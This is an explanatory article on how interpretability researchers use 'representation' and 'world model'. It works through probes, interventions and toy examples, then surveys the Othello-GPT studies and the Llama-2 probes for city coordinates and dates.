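# What "representation" and "world model" mean in machine-learning interpretability, and why papers that use the words are hard to compare

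## What "representation" and "world model" can mean

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights adjusted during training, and passes on a new list. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so the finished network comes with no explanation of what its intermediate numbers stand for. Interpretability researchers try to provide one, and they often describe their findings in terms from psychology and philosophy, saying that a network "represents" the position on a game board or "has a world model" of a city. Neither phrase has an agreed definition, and whether a finding counts as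 true can depend on the definition chosen.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at an internal layer for a given input. To find out what information they carry, a researcher can train a probe, a much smaller model that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the situation, such as whether a door in a story is locked. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, runs it on many texts labeled with the right answers, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe predicts well, the property is decodable from the activations.

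Most probes are linear, meaning that they compute only a weighted sum of the activations. In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Jacob Andreas (2024) gave the usual reason for keeping probes this simple. A large probe might learn to work out the answer itself, and its success would then be evidence about the probe and not about the language model. In one experiment that Andreas described, short texts give instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and a linear probe recovers the exact state of about 75% of the beakers from a language model's activations. The baseline, guessing that no beaker ever changes, scores 63%. Other researchers later showed that tracking only whether a beaker had been emptied gets most of the way to the probe's accuracy.

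A successful probe shows that the information is in the activations. To test whether the network uses it, researchers run interventions, in which they change the activations while the network runs and check whether the output changes as it should if the activations represent what the researchers think they do.

Probes and interventions can give different verdicts, and a very small network is enough to show it. Let the input *p* be 1 when a lamp is lit and 0 when it is off. Two hidden units each copy the input, so *h*₁ = *p* and *h*₂ = *p*. The output is *y* = 1·*h*₁ + 0·*h*₂, which depends on *h*₁ alone because the weight on *h*₂ is zero. A probe on *h*₂ predicts the lamp's state without a single error, and so does a probe on *h*₁. A probe on both together computes *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂, and any pair of weights that adds up to 1 makes it perfect: (1, 0), (0, 1), (½, ½) and so on. Probe accuracy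 therefore gives no hint of which unit matters to the output. Interventions do:

| Lamp lit | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| experimenter sets *h*₁ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| experimenter sets *h*₂ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(An experimenter who sets both units to 0 at once will see the output change, and may credit *h*₂ with an effect that belongs to *h*₁.)

Does *h*₂ represent the state of the lamp? Two people can agree on every number in the table and still give opposite answers.

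### Three levels of "representation"

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort existing accounts of representation into three levels: information, usable information, and information that the system actually uses. They do not rank the levels, and they allow that even they may not all share a single concept.

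In the most permissive sense, an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, provided the dependence is not a fluke. By this definition, *h*₂ is a representation, and a heart rate represents excitement. Machine-learning papers often use the word this way when they call a hidden layer's activity a representation of the input. This lets researchers compare how compactly two layers encode something without first arguing over whether either encoding is "really" a representation.

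If carrying information is enough for representation, almost everything qualifies. Green leaves represent past sunlight, and causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. Content is also vague. A cell in the visual cortex that fires at a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a bit of surface texture, so it represents all of them at once. States also can't misrepresent anything. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. Most people would say that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, but its states carry exactly as much information about the object's location as anybody else's.

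In the usable-information sense, the information must also bear on some task of the system and be in a format from which another part of the system could plausibly extract it. In practice, "plausibly" tends to mean "with a linear probe", so most probing studies use this sense. The signals that leave the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but a weighted sum can extract it only after further processing. A later layer cannot hold more information about the input than the layers that feed it, so the claim "the late layers represent the object and the early ones do not" is false if representation means information, but may well be true if it means usable information.

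Adding a task to the definition also allows for misrepresentation. Suppose that the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain that responds to faces, responds the same way to an electrical outlet. If representation is only information, the region correctly represents "face or outlet", but if its job is to find other people, it has misrepresented the outlet. The researcher chooses both the job and the probe, however, and nothing at this level settles a dispute about either choice. A failed probe does not show that the information is missing, since it may be present in another format, and a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. *h*₂ also passes this test, and real networks contain features like it. Baker and colleagues cite an image classifier that was trained only to name categories, yet a linear probe can recover the object's pose from its middle layers.

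At the strictest level, a state represents a property only if it has the matching causal effect on what the system does next. *h*₁ meets this standard, but *h*₂ does not. Neuroscientists say that the middle temporal area of a monkey's brain represents the direction of motion largely because intervening on it shifts the monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving. The equivalent test for a language model is whether an intervention changes its output in the predicted way. At this level, one can also trace a particular error to its source. If stray sunlight sets *h*₁ to 1 while the lamp is off, the output is wrong because the value in *h*₁ is false, whereas the same fault in *h*₂ would not affect the output.

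Evidence of use is also incomplete, because it can show that a state matters without showing what the state is about. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at them, but people still debate whether the content of that response is "frog food" or "small moving object". Requiring present use also excludes states that will matter later, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound and will understand only after learning the language. In the toy network, *h*₂ would become a representation as soon as an engineer attached a new output to it, even though its own activity had not changed.

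The appropriate level depends on the claim it has to support. An engineer who wants to retrain a network for a new task, or to read a property off its activations, needs only usable information. Anyone who explains a network's answers by what it represents is claiming that the network uses that information, which a probe alone cannot establish. Researchers seem to be aware of this gap. At a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark on a grid the levels at which they thought about representations and published on them. Some people placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and nobody did the reverse. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only a handful of responses, all from people who had chosen to stop at a poster on this subject.

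### Vehicle and content

The word "representation" is also confusing because it can refer to an internal state or to what that state is about. Philosophers call the state the vehicle and what it is about the content. In the toy network, *h*₁ is a vehicle, and its content is that the lamp is lit.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, show that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents. Sometimes it means a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space (a particular pattern across many neurons), and sometimes it means a property of the input, such as a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. This ambiguity does harm because it merges two research questions. The first is which contents a network represents, for instance whether a language model keeps track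 of causes in the world or only of which words go together. The second is whether the vehicles are single neurons or directions across many. A paper that reports "a feature for latitude" may have answered either question.

Researchers can find a vehicle without knowing its content. If the lamp in the toy network is lit exactly when somebody is in the room, *h*₁ correlates equally well with both facts, and no probe on it can show which one it represents. A listener at Andreas's lecture raised this problem by asking how a probe could distinguish between a door being unlocked and someone having walked through it. Andreas answered that if two events always occur together, the model may not need to learn separate representations of them.

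Machine-learning researchers also use "representation" more loosely, for any intermediate pattern of activations, whether or not it has a definite content. Williams and colleagues presume that the word caught on because people took these patterns to encode something the network can use. If so, the loose usage has depended on the strict one from the start.

### Senses of "world model"

The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them, as Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Psychologists use the term "mental model" in much the same sense. The first AI researchers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used a simplified "block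 world" to answer questions about objects on a table. Handmade models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who declared that "the world is its own best model", had given up on them.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, "world model" has a narrower and more exact meaning. It is a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state *s* and an action *a*, written *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) did most to make the phrase popular. It describes an agent with three parts. A vision network compresses each frame of a video game into a short code *z* (32 numbers for a car-racing game). A memory network predicts a probability distribution over the next *z* from the current *z*, the action and its own running state *h*. These two networks make up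 the world model. Together they have about 4.8 million parameters, and they learn from 10,000 recordings of random driving, without any information about the score. The third part, a controller with only 867 parameters, picks each action by a weighted sum.

Ha and Schmidhuber then compared controllers with different inputs. The controller averaged 632 points with *z* alone and wobbled through the sharper corners. It averaged 906 with both *z* and *h*, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game. The memory network computes its predictions from *h*, so the difference is evidence that a model of how the scene changes helped the controller. For another game, in which the agent dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely in a simulation generated by the memory network, which they call a dream, and then moved it to the real game.

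The engineers built this world model as a separate module, so they knew where it was. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, contrast it with research on sequence models, which are networks, such as language models, that learn to predict the next item in a series. Sequence models have no module designated as a world model. When interpretability researchers say that one has a world model, they usually mean that a simple probe can recover the state of the world, such as where the pieces stand on a board or what is in each beaker, from the model's activations. This claim is about the state at one moment and doesn't require the model to compute how an action would change it. Li and colleagues base their own formal definition on states and leave actions to future work. An odd consequence, which they note in a footnote, is that Ha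 and Schmidhuber's network does not necessarily contain a world model in this sense.

Video generators added another meaning of "world model." *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) describes how the term widened from one agent's planning simulator to "world simulators" generally, including programs that build 3D scenes, generators of passive video such as OpenAI's Sora, and interactive environments such as Google DeepMind's Genie. The frames of a generated video serve as states. But many of these generators take no actions as input, and a transition model needs both a state and an action.

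Andreas proposes grading models by which questions a user can answer with them and how much work the user has to add, instead of asking whether something is a model or not. The examples are models of the solar system. With a map of the planets' sizes and distances, a user can answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, but can't work out where the planets will be in three weeks. With an orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, the user can find those positions and the next eclipse by turning the handle. But the orbits are built into the gears, so the user can't find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. That requires a physics simulator, which can handle arbitrary what-if questions but takes far more resources to set up and run. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, which summarises Andreas's essay, Melanie Mitchell ranks a look-up table below all of these, because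 it holds only memorised answers to a fixed set of questions and may not merit the word "model" at all. Li and colleagues use a similar case to explain why they examine the inside of a network. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored table of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

In 2024 Andreas placed language models between maps and orreries when they produce ordinary text, and higher when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. Mitchell saw little evidence of detailed causal simulation. Both judgements predate the current generation of models, but the scale can still change how one reads an experiment. For example, researchers can edit a language model's activations so that it names Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as the head of Apple, without changing what the model has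 stored about Google. Andreas likens this to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which doesn't rearrange the rest of the map or show that it was never a map. Someone who thinks of world models as all or nothing will take the same result as a sign that the language model has none.

### The lack of an accepted definition

In April 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, hosted its first workshop on world models. The panelists, who included Ha and Schmidhuber, were asked what they meant by the term. Their answers "differed substantially", according to *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, a blog post by a researcher who had brought their own mathematical definition to the workshop. Li and colleagues, writing the same year, recall heated conversations in which "it's not clear what people are actually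 arguing about".

Surveys published in 2026 have not settled what "world model" means. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) say that the question of what counts as a world model is fundamental and still open. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) identifies at least six different research objects that go by the name, ranging from environment models that respond to actions to engines that produce synthetic training data. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (October 2026) calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy, the part of an agent that only selects actions, can be interpreted as containing a model of the world.

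Most of these works define "world model", but their definitions classify the same systems differently. Zhu's is broad and covers any learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) requires a predictive model of how an agent and its surroundings change under actions, and states that producing plausible video is not enough. The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, and treats generation and simulation as by-products of good compression. A video generator that accepts no actions therefore meets Zhu's definition but not the robotics survey's. If a probe recovers a board position from a language model's activations, the model meets Zhu's definition, and it may meet Li and colleagues' standard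 if it passes their further checks. The probe result is not relevant to the robotics survey's definition, because it does not show what the model predicts when somebody acts.

The meanings differ because several fields adopted the same words for different purposes, and each kept its own measure of success. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, observe that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its pictures are, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves an agent's performance. Papers can then report strong progress in one sense and remain "incomparable" in another. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) had already divided the literature into work on internal representation and work on predicting the future. The Shanghai team points out that a system can do well at one of these goals and poorly at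 the other. It may infer the facts that matter for a decision and still draw poor pictures, or generate realistic video but lose track of an object that has gone out of view. Interpretability researchers have a third goal, to explain how a network arrives at its output, so they study its internals instead of scoring its predictions.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that probes could recover the locations of cities from a language model's activations, and presented the result as a step towards a literal map of the world. Gary Marcus replied in *muddles about models* that a correlation with space is not a representation of space, and endorsed the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's remark that it all depends on what one means by a "model". In the vocabulary of Baker and colleagues, the probes were evidence of usable information, while Marcus was asking for a model that is causal and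 has meaning, so more accurate probes would not have changed either side's position.

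## Othello-GPT: one network and several verdicts

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Its only input is a list of moves, and since 2022 researchers have asked whether its activations also encode the board position. One group found the position encoded in a complicated way, and another soon found a simple encoding. Others reported that a smaller version of the network never uses the position, or that the full version computes it with many local rules. Several of these studies examined the same published weights, so most of the disagreement is about what should count as a finding.

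### The game and the training data

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then flip. A player with no legal move passes. The list of moves determines the position, but a disc can flip many times and a move can flip discs several squares away, so finding a disc's colour late in the game requires replaying the flips.

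In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. (Li and two co-authors also wrote the 2025 paper on defining "world model".) Each game is a sequence of words from a vocabulary of 60, one for each square except the four filled at the start. The words are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the data explicitly indicates that C4 is next to B4, that there are two players or that a board exists.

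After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games did worse, with 5.17% illegal. Memorised games could not explain the 0.01% rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on the full test set. But a network might predict legal moves well from what the paper calls "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves, without computing the board position.

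### Probing for black and white discs

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% they reached on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then tried probes with one hidden layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum. The error fell to 1.7% at the seventh of the network's eight layers, but stayed near 26% on the random network. They concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

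Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls being unimpressed by the result, because the activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves, from which a powerful enough probe could learn to replay the game. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning. The comparison with the random network answers only part of this objection. That network's activations also carry some information about the moves, and the stronger probe gained almost nothing from them, but training could have made the move list easier to read without making the network encode the board.

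The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They had to repeat the adjustment at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers partly undid the change. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included as an error. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case after the intervention, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions scored against the same edited board.

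A second set of 1,000 cases used positions that no legal game can reach, and the errors averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. These positions could not have appeared in the training games, so the network's predictions can't have come from memorizing what usually follows them. By the strictest of the three standards that Baker and colleagues describe, the network represents the board, regardless of one's view of the probe.

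### Relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours"

In 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found that linear probes work after all. Mitchell recounts that Nanda and collaborators kept the procedure almost unchanged but had the probes predict whether a disc was "mine", "yours" or absent, and accuracy rose to 99.5%. "Mine" means the colour of the player to move. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) explain in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that a black disc therefore counts as the current player's on odd moves and the opponent's on even ones.

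A single square is enough to show why the labels matter so much. Let *s* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. The disc belongs to the player to move exactly when the two signs agree, so *m* = *s* × *c* is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose that the activations contain *s* and *m*:

| Player to move | Disc | *s* (in the activations) | *m* (in the activations) | *c* (black or white) |
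|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| black | white | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| white | black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| white | white | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A linear probe for "mine" or "yours" only has to copy *m*. A linear probe for black or white needs weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a constant *b* that make *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*m* + *b* positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two rows with a black disc require *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > 0 and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* > 0, which add up to *b* > 0. The two rows with a white disc require *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* < 0 and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0, which add up to *b* < 0, so no linear probe can meet all four conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can tell black from white, for instance by computing |*s* + *m*| − 1, which equals *c* in every row.

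The network is the same in both tests. If it had stored *s* and *c* instead, a linear probe could recover black and white but not "mine" and "yours". The claim that "the board is linearly represented" is therefore incomplete without specifying which description of the board is meant, and a linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, compared both versions on a network of the same size. With black and white labels, linear probes scored about 75% at every layer. With the new labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last three. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that could tell empty squares from occupied ones but guessed the colour at random would get about 76% right. The black and white probes had apparently learned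 almost nothing about colour.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reached a similar conclusion with a baseline that uses who placed each disc and how long ago, but deliberately leaves out flips. The baseline scores 80%. On the same games, a linear probe for black and white scores 74%, below the baseline. A non-linear probe scores 89%, which is 45% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, although Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues had used. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline scores 81% and a linear probe scores 99%, or 92% of the distance. Because the baseline omits only flips, the gain over it is evidence that the activations carry the effect of the flips.

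Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" fits the rules of Othello. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's, so the legal moves would stay the same if every disc changed colour and the other player were to move. The network predicts moves for both players, and a single "mine" and "yours" code works for both. Researchers could also edit the board by moving the activations along the linear directions that the new probes had found, and the predicted moves changed to fit. A researcher who tries enough variables will eventually find one that a linear probe can predict, but a variable found by luck would be unlikely to pass that test. Mitchell, who had set out with colleagues to disprove the result and failed, was persuaded that the encoding was real.

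### A board that the network does not use

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, down to a single layer. Even the smallest predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from its activations about as well as from the first layer of a large network.

Hazineh and colleagues started from a position with two possible next moves. They played the second move, then replaced the activations with ones that the probe associated with the board after the first. If the network uses the board, its predictions should now resemble those that follow the first move. The predictions changed this way in an eight-layer network, mostly at the middle layers and early in the game. A network with four layers and only one attention head (the component that gathers information from earlier moves) gave similar results. The edit had little effect in a one-layer network,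 and they concluded that this network did not use the board to choose moves, even though the board could be decoded from its activations.

This is a real example of the spare unit in the lamp example, but the result is narrower than it sounds. The edit changed the output of the network's only layer, so no later layer could work out new legal moves from it. Its failure shows that the network doesn't use the board after that point, but a computation within the layer could still have depended on some of it. Edits at the deep network's last two layers also did nothing, although the probe was most accurate there, and nobody concludes that the deep network never uses the board.

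The finding about late games is harder to dismiss. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may fall back on surface statistics when few squares are left to fill. If so, whether Othello-GPT uses a board representation has a different answer at move 10 than at move 50.

### A bag of local rules

The early studies treated the computation as two steps, in which the network works out the board from the moves and then the legal moves from the board, but they said little about how it does either. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, concludes that Othello-GPT probably combines many rules for each step rather than using a compact procedure. Each rule concerns a small part of the board and is often, but not always, right.

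Lin and colleagues traced one such rule through the first two layers. It applies when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network's estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards one player. Sometimes the discs on those squares belong to the other player, and later layers have to correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues also saw estimates for individual squares move up and down from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network were summing the outputs of many fallible rules.

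For the second step, they counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. They then looked for neurons that are active when any of a small group of these patterns is on the board, and found 610 with an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, above 0.99. In the layers where such neurons are common, they covered about three-quarters of all patterns. Switching one off usually made the corresponding move less likely, by 1.5 percentage points on average, and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, switching a neuron off instead made its move about 15 points more likely, so these neurons seem to suppress moves, perhaps because training rewarded equal probabilities for all legal moves.

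Mitchell thought this was evidence against a world model in the sense that mattered to her, which required the model to be causal, abstract and easy to use. Othello-GPT's board representation was causal, but its rules looked to her more like Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles of ancient astronomy, than like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. The rules give accurate answers for this board but would be of little help on a 10×10 one.

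A commenter on the original post made a good case for the other side. A circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps also consists of simple local operations, with no visible algorithm. An ordinary program for checking legal moves runs as a long series of local checks, which on parallel hardware would look like many unrelated rules. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate all the rules. Another reply pointed out that the obvious way to compute the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. A network with that design may have to check many things at once.

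Later work partly supports the commenter. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes rules that share a template, in which a given number of discs in a given direction need flipping before the line reaches a disc of the other player. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe individual neurons by logical rules about the board and keep the two-step account, in which the network updates a board and then uses it to find legal moves. Neither result establishes that one compact rule generates everything the network does. But rules with a common form are less miscellaneous than the word "bag" in the title of the 2024 post suggests, and Lin and colleagues themselves could not rule out that a succinct algorithm exists alongside the heuristics.

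Even if every rule were independent, the probe and intervention results would still hold. They concern whether the network holds a board and uses it, while the heuristics concern how it gets the board and what it does with it. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) reports that interpretability researchers have converged on a working definition of "world model" as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. A bag of heuristics meets this definition if it produces the right board. The definition may be too broad, because a stored list of moves is also sufficient to reconstruct the board. It needs a limit on how much work the reconstruction may take, which was the issue in the argument over linear probes.

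Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, moved from the board to the rules themselves. Linear probes on the network's activations can separate legal from illegal moves, and can distinguish moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Cao and colleagues leave causal claims to later work, so this is evidence that legality is decodable and no more. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves climbs during a game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. This does not conflict with the 0.01% of Li and colleagues, who checked only the single most likely move. It does show how much the choice of measure can flatter a network. (A version trained on championship games does worse on behavioural tests, where it often treats the same board as two different states if the moves leading to it differ.)

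### Seven language models on the same game

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment by training seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, to predict Othello moves. In their abstract, they report "up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding" and present this as considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board.

The number measures something different from the linear probes' 99.5%. Yuan and Søgaard took the final-layer activations of two models, looked for a transformation that aligns one set with the other, and measured how similar the two became. "Unsupervised" means that they used no board labels. The 99% is a best case, since it is reported as "up to" 99%.

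High similarity shows that two models organise the same games in similar ways. A shared board representation would explain that, but so might the move lists, which were of the same kind for all the models. Two models that stored only which squares players had filled, and in what order, might have very similar representations without either computing a flip. Garg's baseline shows how far such information goes towards predicting the board. Yuan and Søgaard did not intervene on the activations either, so their result cannot show that the models use what they share. It is evidence that the Othello-GPT findings were not peculiar to one architecture, but it is weaker evidence that a network represents the board than the work from 2022 and 2023.

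| Study | What it measured | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2022) | probe errors for black, white and empty; predicted moves after edits | decodable and causally used | board present in a non-linear code, and used |
| Nanda (2023) | linear probe accuracy for mine, yours and empty; effect of linear edits | linearly decodable and causally used | board present in a linear code, and used |
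| Hazineh and colleagues (2023) | the same in networks of one to eight layers | linearly decodable; causally used | both in deeper networks, only the first with one layer |
| Lin and colleagues (2024) | rules that individual neurons and circuits follow | a compact algorithm | probably many local heuristics |
| Yuan and Søgaard (2025) | similarity of activations between pairs of models | agreement across models | models share features of the game |
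| Garg (2026) | probe accuracy above a baseline that ignores flips | decodable beyond simple move records | yes for mine and yours; no for a linear black and white probe |
| Cao and colleagues (2026) | probes for legal and illegal moves; probability of illegal moves | rules decodable and mostly followed | yes, with more errors late in the game |

### From a board position to "understanding"

Othello-GPT is famous mostly for what people have inferred from it about language models. The best-known inference comes from Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng (2023) calls the work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and has "little doubt" that networks trained on human text build them too. He is comfortable saying that these networks understand the world to some extent. He adds that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding,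 which makes the question one for philosophy.

Othello-GPT holds a board position and uses it, but the claim that a language model does anything similar with text is an extrapolation from a network of 25 million parameters and a world with 64 squares. In Othello, the moves determine the position exactly, and the network needs the position to predict well. A newspaper article does not determine the state of the world it describes, and a model can often predict the next word without that information. The experiment with seven language models does not test the claim about text, because those models learned Othello from Othello games.

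*From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that language models should develop internal world models and states that "they do". It offers Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration, with the full board encoded linearly at over 99% accuracy. That figure is correct only when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than black and white.

Some philosophical accounts reach a favourable verdict more carefully, by stating what the network is supposed to understand. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines the target as the rules for how an Othello position changes and which moves are legal, and considers whether the network has an internal model of that target. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call Othello-GPT "a compelling affirmative example" of an internal model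 of an external state, which they treat as one of several kinds of understanding. The interventions can support claims this modest.

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that tracking states, even perfectly, does not amount to human-like understanding. Their main example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a hypothetical computer built from spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input row has 641 dominoes, one particular domino never falls. An observer who tracks every domino can explain that its neighbours never fell, and can trace that back to the first push. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but no record of standing and fallen dominoes contains that fact.

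They make the same point about mathematical proofs, where one can check every step and still not know why the steps come in that order. Their last case is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. A student may picture electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. On Karl Popper's view, that student has not understood the theory.

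An obvious reply is that a world model could include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, no failure of understanding could count against the theory, and the understanding would come from whatever someone had put into the states. This answer works against a defender who adds states after each failure. It is less convincing against one who names the state in advance, since a researcher could probe a network for primality and intervene on it as Li and colleagues did with discs. Even so, it is useful to require that a claim of understanding specify which facts the model tracks. For Othello-GPT, these are the contents of 64 squares. The experiments did not test whether the network had learned why a player would want a corner, and training on random moves did not require it to.

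Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants nearly everything that Gupta and Pruthi dispute but still finds a gap between using a map and making one. Two systems could hold the same accurate map of six places and use the same search procedure. Both could then find the shortest route between any two places, including routes the mapmaker never thought of. But if both were given a full report on a different network of passages, covering all 15 possible connections between the six places, one might draw a new map while the other kept its old one because it had no procedure for making maps. Questions about the original map could not reveal this difference, however difficult they were.

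Under this argument, Ng's claim about Othello-GPT holds only in a limited form. The interventions show that the trained network has a board representation and uses it, even for positions that no legal game can reach. The training run shows that this training process can produce such a representation from move lists. Neither shows that the trained network, with its weights fixed, could work out the rules of another game from examples. People who hear that a system "understands" Othello may well expect that it could, since a person who understands one board game usually picks up a variant quickly. Wu does not attribute this stronger claim to Ng, and notes that Li explicitly declined to infer understanding when explaining the results to a wider audience.

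A researcher could test the stronger claim by freezing Othello-GPT's weights, giving it the opening moves of games played under a changed flipping rule, and checking whether its later predictions follow the new rule. The probing and intervention studies tested only how the network applies the rules it was trained on.

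## City coordinates and dates read out of language models

Unlike Othello-GPT, which learned a single game from lists of moves, the language models in Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) were trained on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark took the phrase "world model" literally and used probes to recover a map of the world from these models. In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Barenholtz recovered a less precise version of the same map from word statistics, without running a language model.

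### Probing for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names. Three contain places, with 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The others contain 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with release dates, and 28,389 newspaper headlines with publication dates. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of language models Meta released in 2023, and saved the activations at the last word piece of the name. They then trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or the date from those activations.

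They scored the probes mainly by R², which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²

Here *yᵢ* is the true latitude of a place, *ŷᵢ* is the predicted latitude and *ȳ* is the average latitude. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Because the formula squares the errors, large errors affect the score disproportionately. Placing a Norwegian town in Brazil lowers the score far more than confusing two towns in Norway.

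For the smallest Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, R² was 0.88 on places around the world and 0.79 on years of death. The largest, with 70 billion, reached 0.91 and 0.84. Scores on places in New York were much lower (0.36 at best), which Gurnee and Tegmark had expected because most of the entries are obscure. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking the model for the location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

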